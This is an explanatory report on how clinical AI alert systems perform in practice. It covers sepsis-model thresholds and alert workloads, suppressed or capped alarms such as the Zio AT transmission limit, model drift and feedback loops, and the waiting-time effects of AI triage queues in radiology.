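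Many of those short stays were probably emergency visits by people who went home the same day. A model can easily tell these patients from very sick inpatients. At Mass General Brigham, such visits made up 68% of the total. When Dutta and colleagues included only patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

The AUROC for individual scores fell less at other hospitals. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12. Both studies used locally adjusted models. The Tufts figure also averages separate results for each hour of the stay, so it excludes any gain from high scores and sepsis both being most common soon after arrival, which may explain part of the difference. The share of correct alerts was still low everywhere. At the four systems, 3% to 5% of alerts were correct for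 sepsis within 12 hours, or one in every 21 to 35.

The best way to count alerts depends on what staff do with them. If an alert puts the patient on a watchlist that a doctor reviews once, counting by stay is more useful. Wong and colleagues found that between one in eight and one in four scores above the threshold came from a patient who developed sepsis later in the stay, which may be good enough for a watchlist. If every alert interrupts a nurse, counting by the hour better reflects the nurse's experience, although it overstates interruptions if the hospital uses a silencing window.

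### When staff can check only half the alerts

A hospital can estimate how many alerts its staff can check by dividing the available staff time by the time each check takes. A nurse who has two hours a shift for checks and needs 15 minutes for each can handle eight alerts per shift.

A threshold that produced an average of eight alerts a shift would still be too low. If alerts arrived at random at that rate, the nurse would get more than eight in about 41% of shifts. To limit that to one shift in 20, the average would have to be about 4.7. Real alerts cluster more than random ones. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on, so a busy evening in the emergency department would bring many alerts at once.

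Suppose that the Tufts staff could check only 70 of the 140 alerts from 1,000 stays. If they answered 70 at random, they would find about ten of the 20 patients with sepsis. The hospital could instead raise the threshold until only 70 alerts remained. To estimate how many cases those 70 would include, this example assumes that the scores of patients with and without sepsis form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres 1.46 standard deviations apart:

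Sensitivity = Φ(1.46 − c)

Share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert = Φ(−c)

Here c is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the average score of patients without sepsis, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Setting c at 1.155 reproduces the Tufts sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 87.6%. The assumed curve has an AUROC of 0.85, close to the 0.86 that Tuttle and colleagues measured. Raising c to 1.58 lowers the sensitivity to 45% and leaves 70 alerts.

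| Per 1,000 stays | Alerts checked | Sepsis found | False alerts checked | Sepsis missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every alert | 140 | 20 | 120 | 13 |
| Check half at random | 70 | 10 | 60 | 23 |
| Raise the threshold | 70 | 15 | 55 | 18 |

With the higher threshold, staff find five more cases than they would by choosing at random and doing the same amount of work, but five fewer than if they had time to check everything.

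The Mass General Brigham results show the same pattern without an assumed curve. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 212 patients per 1,000 stays and caught 24 of 29 cases. At a higher threshold, where sensitivity was 60%, it flagged about 88 patients and caught about 18 cases. If staff could check only 88 patients and chose them at random from the 212, they would find about ten cases.

Checking the highest-scored alerts first finds more cases than checking alerts at random only if higher scores are right more often than scores just above the threshold. Staff also don't choose at random. A nurse who has just examined a patient may reasonably skip that patient's alert, and staff who use such knowledge well enough could find more cases than they would by following the model's ranking.

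A higher threshold also makes the staff shortage harder to see. If staff leave 70 alerts unanswered, the hospital has a record of them and can look up what happened to those patients. After the threshold is raised, the record shows that staff answered every alert, and the five additional patients who were missed look the same as any others with low scores.

### Weighing false alerts against missed cases

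Whether finding five more cases is worth another 70 checks depends on how much a check costs and how much good it does. Net benefit, a common measure in medical statistics, combines the two:

Net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts, n is the number of patients, and t is the lowest chance of sepsis at which a check is worth doing. If staff are willing to check 20 patients to find one case, t is 5%, and the harm of a false alert counts as one-nineteenth of the benefit of a true alert. The threshold on the model's score is separate from t, since an Epic score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis.

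For the 1,000 Tufts stays, with t at 5%, the sum is 20 − 120 ÷ 19 = 13.7, so the alerts are worth as much as finding about 14 cases with no false alerts. With t at 10%, the sum is 6.7. At 20% it is negative, so staff would do better to ignore the alerts.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a simple way to find these limits. An alert system is better than checking nobody if its positive predictive value is above t, and better than checking everybody if the event rate among unflagged patients is below t. At Tufts, these two figures were 14.5% and 1.5%. At this alert threshold, a hospital that would not check seven patients to find one case should ignore the alerts, and one that would check 70 should check everyone.

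The choice of t also affects which threshold is best. When t is 5%, the lower threshold, with 140 alerts, gives a net benefit of 13.7 per 1,000 stays, compared with 12.1 for the higher threshold, with 70 alerts. When t is 10%, the higher threshold is better (8.9 compared with 6.7), even if the hospital has enough staff to check every alert. Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary unless t reflects the real harms and benefits of the action.

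The standard net benefit formula assumes that staff act on every alert. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adjust it for limited resources and call the result realised net benefit. In the Tufts example, with the threshold t at 5%, checking 70 alerts at random gives 10 − 60 ÷ 19 = 6.8, about half of the 13.7 from the standard formula. Raising the threshold recovers most of the loss.

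Singh and colleagues describe a model that recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are free. They call this an absolute constraint, because once the beds are full, a recommendation cannot help the next patient. The constraint is relative if the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. Converting beds recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then costs more.

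A hospital could borrow staff to check alerts in the same way. On the assumed curve, another 35 checks beyond the first 70 would find about three more cases and 32 false alerts. With the usual weight on each false alert, the extra checks add about 1.3 to the net benefit. If taking a nurse from another ward doubles that weight, they reduce the net benefit by about 0.4, and the hospital should leave the nurse where they are.

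Hoessly shows that if two models flag the same number of patients, the one with the higher positive predictive value has the higher net benefit. A hospital that can check 70 patients should therefore compare how many of each model's top 70 patients have sepsis, rather than comparing AUROCs, which also reflect how well the models rank hundreds of patients whom nobody will check.

Net benefit can still overstate a sepsis model's value, because it counts every true alert in full, even if a doctor has already started treatment. In the 2021 test of Epic's first model, 6,971 stays had an alert, but only 183 of them (one in 38) involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The second model may have a similar problem. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC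 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Leaving out scores from after the orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

### A curve that shows the workload

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) plots the number of alerts against the share of events caught. The model, called the PICU Warning Index, covers the paediatric intensive care unit of about 100 beds at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. It predicts four kinds of emergency: resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline and unplanned insertion of a breathing tube. The team trained it on admissions from 2014 to 2020 and tested it on 6,929 admissions from 2021 and 2022.

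In the test, software calculated a score every hour and allowed one alert per patient in any 12 hours. The team tried many thresholds and, for each, measured the alerts per patient per day and the share of emergencies that had an alert in the 24 hours before. The table converts the results into alerts per 12-hour shift for 100 beds. The test data included 504 emergencies in 60,251 patient-days. At that rate, a 100-bed unit would have about five emergencies every six days.

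| System | Alerts per shift | Emergencies with an alert beforehand | Alerts per emergency caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New index, low threshold | 10 | 80% | about 30 |
| New index, middle threshold | 5 | 66% | about 18 |
| New index, high threshold | 1.5 | 38% | about 9 |
| Hospital's existing rule-based tool | 5 | 38% | about 31 |

A manager can read the capacity-based threshold from such a curve. If the unit can discuss five patients a shift, the index catches 66% of emergencies, compared with 38% for the existing tool at the same workload. Going from five alerts a shift to ten would catch one more emergency every eight or nine days, with about 85 extra alerts over that time.

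The study also shows that some measures greatly understate how many alerts staff will receive. In the conventional test, the team compared scores from before an emergency with scores from one random moment in each uneventful admission. At 80% sensitivity two hours ahead, the index raised only 1.6 alerts for each true one. When the team ran it continuously and counted each admission once, the ratio rose to 9.3. Counting every alert gives about 30. Mehta and colleagues recommend reporting alerts per patient-day for this reason. Counted by admission, the existing tool raised 1.6 times as many alerts per true alert as the index at the same sensitivity, but it raised more than three times as many alerts a day.

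These results come from stored records at one hospital, and nobody responded to the index's alerts. More than half of its 550 inputs describe medication, so it may partly detect that doctors are already worried about a child.

### A fixed budget on a bad day

A threshold chosen from past records produces the expected number of alerts only while patients resemble those in the records. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before the hospitals' first cases to three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the number of alerts a day rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Alerts rose because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many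 alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were correct.

A hospital could prevent a surge in alerts by setting a daily limit and sending alerts only for the highest scores. The workload then stays the same, but the threshold rises when more patients are ill, so a patient whose score would trigger an alert on a quiet day may not get one on a busy day.

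If an outbreak doubled the number of sepsis cases in the earlier example from 33 to 66 per 1,000 stays, the budget of 70 alerts would find 27 cases instead of 15, on the same assumed curve. Missed cases would rise from 18 to 39, but staff might well think the system had improved, because 39% of alerts would be right instead of 21%. If the hospital had kept its threshold unchanged instead, it would have had 83 alerts and found 30 cases. The budget would cause more missed cases if the outbreak also raised the scores of patients without sepsis, because they would compete for the same 70 places.

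Timing is another difficulty, because the software cannot predict at noon how ill the evening's patients will be. If it sends an alert whenever a score crosses the threshold, it may reach the limit on alerts before the evening, but if it holds some back, patients who are already ill at noon may have to wait.

A hospital that caps its alerts can see what it is missing only if it also counts the patients who passed the usual threshold but got no alert. If the 24 hospitals had capped their alerts at the earlier level of 953 a day, that count would have reached 410 a day three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases.

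## How does a critical alarm get missed or hidden?

A hospital that caps its alerts chooses to leave some patients out, but other critical events go unnoticed without anyone deciding that they should. An alert can help only if the software scores the patient in time, the score passes the threshold, no rule suppresses the alert, and the message reaches someone. The model also has to stay accurate as patients and treatments change, partly in response to its own alerts.

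### The score stays below the threshold

When Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model at the Tufts hospitals, the score reached the threshold of 25 before sepsis began in 650 of 1,049 cases (62%). The median warning time in those cases was two hours, and a quarter had 45 minutes or less. In the other 399 cases (38%), according to the paper, the score exceeded 25 only at the time of the event, so an alert would have given no advance warning.

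The share of cases that the model caught depended heavily on age:

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 0.8% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 9% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 32% | 14% | 0.75 |

The threshold missed 35 of the 54 cases in patients under 34. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be between about 24% and 49%, still well below the figure for patients over 69. A likely reason is that sepsis was ten times rarer among the young, whose scores tend to be low, so a single threshold is stricter for them. Poor ranking doesn't explain the difference, because the model ranked young patients more accurately than old ones.

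A lower threshold for young patients would add little work, even if it tripled their alerts, because these patients triggered only about 80 in 11 weeks, compared with about 2,700 from patients over 69. But it would not solve the larger problem among patients over 69, who accounted for about 180 of the 399 missed cases. Almost a third of the patients in that age group who did not have sepsis already triggered an alert.

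### The software lacks the data it needs

Epic's model is unreliable in the first hour after arrival if the laboratory has not yet returned a blood count, so Epic recommends discarding those early scores. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count from their test at four health systems. The exclusion removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

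The 60% sensitivity at each system applies only to the cases left after exclusions. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Staff probably recognised many of the excluded patients themselves, since the study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and given antibiotics. But Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between hospitals partly to patient volume and laboratory access. A crowded emergency department with a slow laboratory would therefore get less help from the model than a quiet one.

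A model can also treat missing patient data as a sign of low risk. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update to a model that predicts, three hours after arrival, which emergency patients the hospital will admit. The original model used triage details and vital signs. The team retrained it once on the same kinds of data and once with laboratory results added, which 83% of patients had by the three-hour mark. Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores.

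| | Retrained on the old data | With laboratory results | With laboratory results and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Admitted patients flagged | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results flagged | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

The update improved the AUROC and flagged more of the admitted patients overall, but it flagged far fewer of those without laboratory results. Of about 889 such patients in each test, it flagged 38, down from 167 before the update. At a second hospital, the share of these patients flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

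Siddappa and colleagues trace most of this loss to a marker for whether a patient had any laboratory results. Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so the model learned to associate having no tests with lower risk. This association holds on average, since the hospital admitted 23% of untested patients and 45% of all patients. But it is a poor basis for an alert meant to catch patients whom doctors have overlooked, because a doctor's lack of concern lowers the score.

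Separate thresholds restored the untested patients' share of the list with almost no loss for the others. The repair was incomplete for Black patients at the first hospital, where the list flagged 11.7% of those who were admitted without laboratory results, compared with 14.2% before the update. Hospital admission is also a much broader outcome than an emergency. For intensive care or death, the share of untested patients on a list of the top 5% fell less, from 31% to 23%, and each test included only about 24 such patients.

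Old test results can also make a model's risk scores misleading. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), which presents a logging system called Medlog, found that risk scores in a live system fell as the latest laboratory results aged. The model was partly treating recent test orders as a sign that doctors were worried. Staff could think a patient was recovering when the score had fallen because nobody had taken blood for a while.

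### A silencing window hides the next alert

Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silencing window at Tufts, the average AUROC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and that these silence later alerts closer to its onset.

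Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold at noon and triggers an alert. A nurse checks the patient and finds nothing wrong, and the software sends no more alerts until 8 p.m. Sepsis begins at 10 p.m. Tuttle and colleagues counted an alert as true if sepsis followed within eight hours, so the noon alert would count as false, but any alert from 2 p.m. onwards would count as true. The silencing window therefore reduces the warning from eight hours to two. If the score is below the threshold at 8 p.m., the next alert comes later or not at all.

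This is worse because alerts and sepsis at Tufts were both most common early in a stay. An alert in the second hour would silence the system until the tenth.

Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend silencing. In their simulation, an eight-hour silencing window substantially reduced the number of alerts at all four health systems. But they say that silencing "cannot improve alert accuracy", and most of the remaining alerts were false.

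Both positions are reasonable because the teams measured different things. Wong and colleagues counted interruptions, while Tuttle and colleagues measured how well the model still separated patients about to develop sepsis from the rest. The fall in AUROC may also overstate the harm. If the patient in the example had developed sepsis at six in the evening, the noon alert would have been correct and the window would have hidden only repeats. An hourly count could still record the afternoon as several hours without a warning.

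The risk from a silent window therefore depends on what staff do after the first alert. They lose little without further alerts if they examine the patient and then repeat the vital signs every hour. But if they dismiss the alert and take the silence as reassurance, the patient may go eight hours with less protection than before. A hospital could limit the risk by ending the window early when the score rises well above the level that triggered the first alert.

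### The device stops transmitting

The Zio AT is a heart-monitoring patch that patients wear on the chest at home for up to 14 days. A wireless gateway sends possible rhythm disturbances to the manufacturer, iRhythm, where deep-learning software analyses them and staff notify the patient's doctor if necessary. The patch also records continuously, and the doctor receives a full report at the end.

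The US Food and Drug Administration's *Warning Letter* (2023) describes a limit in this design. The device could transmit only 100 events reported by the patient and 500 detected automatically. Once it reached either limit, it sent no more events of that type, although the patch kept recording. A patient averaging more than about 36 automatically detected events a day would reach the limit before the 14 days were over. A patient with 100 a day would reach it on the fifth day, and even accurate analysis software would miss the automatically detected events of the remaining nine days because it would never receive them.

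A cap of this kind is worse than the daily alert budget described earlier, which goes to the highest scores. The Zio AT used its allowance on events in the order they arrived, so a run of minor disturbances could exhaust it before a fatal one occurred, and the patients with the most events ran out first.

FDA inspectors who visited the company in July and August 2022 found 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that warranted an immediate call to the doctor but went unreported during the wear period because of the limit. One patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia, and the report came a week later. The complaints also included two deaths. In one, the patient had ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation. The doctor had asked to be told immediately about these rhythms but was told eight days after the event. The inspectors called the device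 a contributing factor in that death, although ventricular fibrillation can kill within minutes and a prompt call might not have saved the patient.

Patients had no way of knowing that transmission had stopped. The patch and gateway gave no light or sound after reaching the limit, and the manual said that they "do not flash or make noise" when working normally. Doctors got a small notice on a report, but the instructions did not explain what it meant or what to do. iRhythm told the FDA that the limit was a design limitation, not a defect. The FDA replied that a limit is a defect if patients reach it more often than the design intended. It also objected that iRhythm had marketed the device for high-risk patients, although the agency had cleared it only for patients who did not need real-time monitoring.

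The inspectors also found that if a patient's registration was incomplete, the company collected the recordings but nobody could read them. Some reports were waiting for billing or insurance details.

In September 2022, iRhythm began a recall to add both problems to the device's instructions, according to the FDA recall record. iRhythm (2024) announced that the FDA had cleared further design and labelling changes, for release in 2025, to address the concerns in the warning letter. In the announcement, iRhythm did not say whether the limit had changed. According to its annual report for 2025, the company still makes the Zio AT and has applied for clearance of a successor.

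### Patients or treatments change

A model can also become less suitable without any change to its software, a problem known as drift. This happened suddenly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong and colleagues counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model at 24 US hospitals and found that the share of patients triggering an alert on a given day rose from 9% before the first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after them, and to 23% two weeks later.

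The surge in alerts may have been justified, because the patients still in hospital were sicker. But even a correct alert could lead staff to the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections and COVID-19 is viral.

Pausing the sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan stopped the excess of alerts but created an immediate risk. Patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis no longer triggered a warning, and a nurse on the ward could no longer tell whether no alert meant a low score or a system that was off.

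Drift that lowers scores is harder to notice. If a ward starts treating fever earlier, for example, the model will receive lower temperatures and may give infected patients lower scores. Staff then get fewer alerts and are unlikely to complain. *A global log for medical AI* describes one way to look for such changes. Its log tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods, using a method that detects small changes as they accumulate. The AUROC for predicting circulatory failure was lower in women than in men.

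The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent patients. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites simulations of sepsis prediction during events such as the pandemic, in which retrained models did better than unchanged ones. But the model has already influenced the care of recent patients.

### The model learns from its own effects

Successful treatment can make a correct alert look false. In a hypothetical example, 100 patients share a pattern of vital signs, and 40 of them will deteriorate without early treatment. The model alerts when a patient's risk reaches 30%.

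1. The model learned from records that predate its use, so it estimates a risk of 40% and alerts staff to all 100 patients.
2. Staff treat everyone early, which prevents half of the emergencies. Twenty patients deteriorate.
3. The records now show 20 true alerts and 80 false ones. Twenty of the "false" alerts were for patients whom the treatment saved.
4. The hospital retrains the model on these records. It learns that the pattern carries a risk of 20%, which is below the threshold.
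5. The next 100 patients with the same pattern trigger no alert and get no early treatment, and 40 deteriorate.

Another retraining would bring the alert back, because the newest records would again show a risk of 40%. Even without retraining, managers who saw the positive predictive value drop from 40% to 20% might raise the threshold or turn the alert off.

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this process with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. After one round of retraining, a model set to detect 90% of deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, so it flagged more survivors to find the same share of deaths. If specificity fell from 80% to 60%, false alerts would double. A unit without time for the extra checks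 would have to raise the threshold and miss more patients.

One model can also distort the data that another relies on. In the same study, a model that predicts deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the team trained it after a kidney injury model came into use. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives the example of a sepsis alert. Preventing sepsis also prevents some deaths, so a later model learns the wrong relationship between a patient's condition and the risk of death. When two models ran at once, acting on one model's predictions reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

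These results come from simulations, and the size of the effect in a real hospital depends on how much the alerts change care. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis rate at their four health systems stayed about the same after Epic's second model replaced the first. That is somewhat reassuring about the switch, but the first model had already been sending alerts, so the earlier records did not show care without a model.

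More recent work suggests that the damage from a feedback loop can be hard to see. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that it may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a study of hospital records in which repeated updates could raise the false positive rate while the AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history was safer than updating with only the latest data, probably because older records dilute the model's influence on the data. But they also dilute real changes in patients, so a model retrained this way adapts more slowly to drift.

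Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They suggest that hospitals record when a model has influenced a patient's care. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) goes further and argues for keeping a group of patients whose doctors do not see the scores. Their records would show the risk under ordinary care, which a retrained model needs to learn. But if the alerts work, patients in that group miss the benefit. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that could show whether acting on predictions changes the outcomes. The test uses a set number of cases, and an organisation can repeat it at intervals.

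Suppressed alarms create a different loop because nobody checks them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alarms call for treatment and a filter silences 600, including ten of the 50. No nurse comes, so the record shows no treatment soon after those ten alarms. Under labelling rules like those in the Rotterdam project, all ten count as non-actionable. The filter then appears in the records to have made no mistakes, even though it silenced 20% of the alarms that called for treatment. Retraining on those records would reinforce the mistake. Only a later alarm, a worsening patient or a deliberate check of suppressed alarms could correct it.

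### What a standard accuracy test reveals

In a standard test, researchers run a model on stored records and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. This test reliably detects only scores that stay too low, and the overall sensitivity can hide low sensitivity in a particular group, such as patients under 34 at Tufts.

| Cause of the missed event | Does the standard test reveal it? | What else a hospital could check |
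|---|---|---|
| Score below the threshold | Yes, on average | Sensitivity by age and other groups |
| Late or missing data | Not if the test excludes unscored patients | All patients who had the event, with and without test results |
| Silencing window | Only if the test applies the window | How much warning remains with silencing on |
| Transmission limit | No | Whether test events reach a doctor after heavy use |
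| Drift | Only up to the date of the records | Accuracy and alert numbers over time |
| Feedback | No, because the outcomes are already distorted | Outcomes in patients treated without the model |

Simulating live use on stored data helps, but it can still miss problems. Before the Medlog results, researchers had tested the effect of irregular measurements by resampling old records as if staff had measured every patient at equal intervals. They found only a minor effect, but it was substantially larger in the live system. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* cites a multinational study which found that most models for continuously predicting kidney injury had not been evaluated under realistic conditions of use. For the Zio AT, the company's complaint files had contained the evidence for about three years before the inspectors read them.

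## What happens to cases placed lower in the queue?

Ranking scans does not give radiologists more time, so a radiologist who reads one scan sooner has to read another later. If the software wrongly places an urgent scan near the bottom of the list, the radiologist may reach it too late.

### The arithmetic of a ranked queue

Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Each scan takes ten minutes on average, though the time varies widely, and the radiologist is busy reading 90% of the time. AI software flags 20% of the scans. After finishing each scan, the radiologist reads any waiting flagged scans, in order of arrival, before the others.

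Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for queues of this kind. With two groups and the same reading times in both, they simplify to:

- Average wait without ranking = ρS ÷ (1 − ρ)
- Average wait for flagged scans = ρS ÷ (1 − pρ)
- Average wait for the rest = ρS ÷ [(1 − pρ) × (1 − ρ)]

S is the average reading time, ρ is the load (the share of time the radiologist is busy) and p is the share of scans flagged. The term ρS, here nine minutes, is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the current one.

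Without ranking, the average wait is 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 minutes. With ranking, a flagged scan waits only for the scan being read and for earlier flagged scans. Flagged scans take up 18% of the radiologist's time, so their average wait is 9 ÷ 0.82, or about 11 minutes. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for flagged scans that arrive while it waits, so its average wait is 9 ÷ (0.82 × 0.1), or about 110 minutes. The average over all scans is still 90 minutes.

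| Load | Share flagged | Wait without ranking | Flagged scans | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 90 min | 11 min | 110 min |
| 90% | 50% | 90 min | 16 min | 164 min |
| 50% | 20% | 10 min | 5.6 min | 11.1 min |

Ranking has little effect when the queue is short. At 50% load, it shortens the wait for a flagged scan by about four minutes and lengthens the wait for other scans by one minute. At 90% load, those figures are 79 and 20 minutes.

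Any urgent scan that the AI misses waits with the unflagged scans. At the higher load, if the software flags 90% of urgent scans, those wait 11 minutes and the other 10% wait 110. The average wait for urgent scans falls from 90 minutes to 21, but patients whose urgent scans are missed wait 20 minutes longer than before.

A lower threshold would miss fewer urgent scans, but each missed one would wait longer. If the software flagged half of all scans and caught 97% of the urgent ones, it would miss three in 100 urgent scans instead of ten, but those three would wait 164 minutes each. The average wait for urgent scans would still be 21 minutes.

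Small changes in reading time can matter more than the order in which scans are read. If checking the software's marks added half a minute to every scan, the load would rise to 94.5% and the average wait would double to 180 minutes. If the software instead saved a minute per scan, the average wait would fall to 38 minutes, even without ranking.

In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the FDA (2023) applied queueing theory to this kind of software. In their main example, one scan in ten shows the disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%. A single radiologist takes ten minutes per scan on average and interrupts their reading whenever a flagged scan arrives. At 80% load, ranking cuts the wait for scans that show the disease from 40 minutes to about 4. At 30% load, it saves only a few minutes.

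The FDA team concludes that such software is most effective in busy, short-staffed clinics, but the scans it misses are also delayed the most there. With the same inputs, the 5% of diseased scans that the software misses would wait about 50 minutes instead of 40.

### The longest waits

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020), an early simulation study, reported both the average waits and the longest ones, which averages do not show. The team timed 1,408 chest X-rays at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf and had a radiologist label another 600 to estimate how common each problem was. They then simulated about a million X-rays over 11,000 days. Software checked each X-ray for eight findings and ranked it by the most urgent one it found, with a collapsed lung as the top priority.

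The table gives the minutes from X-ray to finished report.

| Simulation | Collapsed lung: average | Collapsed lung: longest | Normal X-ray: average | Normal X-ray: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 | 80 | 940 |
| Ranked, few false positives | 36 | 1,178 | 114 | 2,093 |
| Ranked, few missed findings | 37 | 1,293 | 102 | 2,094 |
| Ranked, with a maximum wait | 39 | 979 | 114 | 1,412 |
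| Ranked by a perfect classifier | 30 | 320 | 132 | 2,087 |

When set to produce few false positives, the software missed 18% of collapsed lungs. Reports on collapsed lungs came 44 minutes sooner on average, but the longest wait grew by almost five hours. Lowering the threshold until the software missed only 5% did not shorten the longest wait, because more healthy patients were moved to the front and the collapsed lungs it still missed had more X-rays ahead of them.

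Under the maximum-wait rule, the software gives an X-ray the highest priority once it has waited for a set time, regardless of the classifier's result. In the simulation, this cut the longest wait for a collapsed lung from 1,178 minutes to 979 and added only three minutes to the average. The longest wait was still above the 890 minutes without ranking, probably because several overdue X-rays could reach the front together and have to wait for one another.

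The limit is hard to set. In the example at 90% load, about 15% of scans would wait more than three hours even if they were read in order of arrival, so a three-hour limit would send many routine scans to the front and undo much of the ranking. A ten-hour limit would preserve the ranking but would not help a patient who needs treatment within one hour. The limit prevents extreme delays, but the hospital still needs another way to find urgent cases the AI missed, such as a call from the doctor who ordered the scan.

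Baltruschat and colleagues treated every collapsed lung as equally urgent, although some are small and others can kill quickly. Each longest wait comes from a single X-ray among a million, so small differences between these waits mean little.

### Urgent conditions the AI does not look for

A scan can also drop down the list when the AI works as designed. The FDA has cleared more than 87 devices that flag scans for radiologists, and most look for a single condition. Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA extended the agency's queueing model to departments that use several of these devices.

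One example includes three emergencies: a blocked large artery in the brain, bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering (subdural), and bleeding closer to the brain's surface (subarachnoid). The department has AI software for the first two but not for subarachnoid bleeding. Compared with having no AI, patients with the first two conditions wait much less, while those with subarachnoid bleeding wait considerably longer.

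The formulas for a ranked queue give a rough estimate of this effect. With the paper's inputs, an 80% load and 30 minutes per scan, scans would wait an average of two hours without ranking. With ranking, patients with either of the two targeted conditions wait about 80 minutes less on average, and those with subarachnoid bleeding wait about 20 minutes more. A few patients with subarachnoid bleeding wait less because the software misclassifies it as the targeted kind of bleeding.

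A department could buy another device that flags subarachnoid bleeding, but each new device moves more scans to the front of the queue and lengthens the wait for the rest. It could also rank the devices, so that scans flagged for a blocked artery come before those flagged for bleeding. In the model, ranking saves the top group a little more time but makes the groups below it wait longer.

No hospital data have yet confirmed the model for several devices, because researchers would need the diagnosis and timings of every patient on the list. The simpler model, which covers one device, has better evidence. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared that model with real reporting times for CT scans (detailed cross-sectional X-rays) of patients with suspected blood clots in the lungs. Mastrianni and colleagues regard this comparison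 as validation of the one-device model.

### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of ranking by AI, tested whether it led to faster diagnosis of lung cancer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's analysis of 93,326 X-rays from adults whose family doctors had referred them for a chest X-ray at five hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS). The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024.

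The team randomised days instead of patients. Qure.ai's qXR software analysed every X-ray, and the radiologist or specialist radiographer writing the report could see its marks. Only on days with prioritisation, the software also sent a notification to the worklist for each X-ray it flagged as possibly abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. The trial therefore measured the effect of prioritisation alone, not of AI help with reading the X-rays.

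| Median | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| X-ray to any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| X-ray to urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| X-ray to lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| X-ray to start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancer stage at diagnosis also did not differ significantly. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the X-ray, so the median time to CT across all scans is longer than the median time to diagnosis. The scans within 14 days are a better test, and they show no difference.

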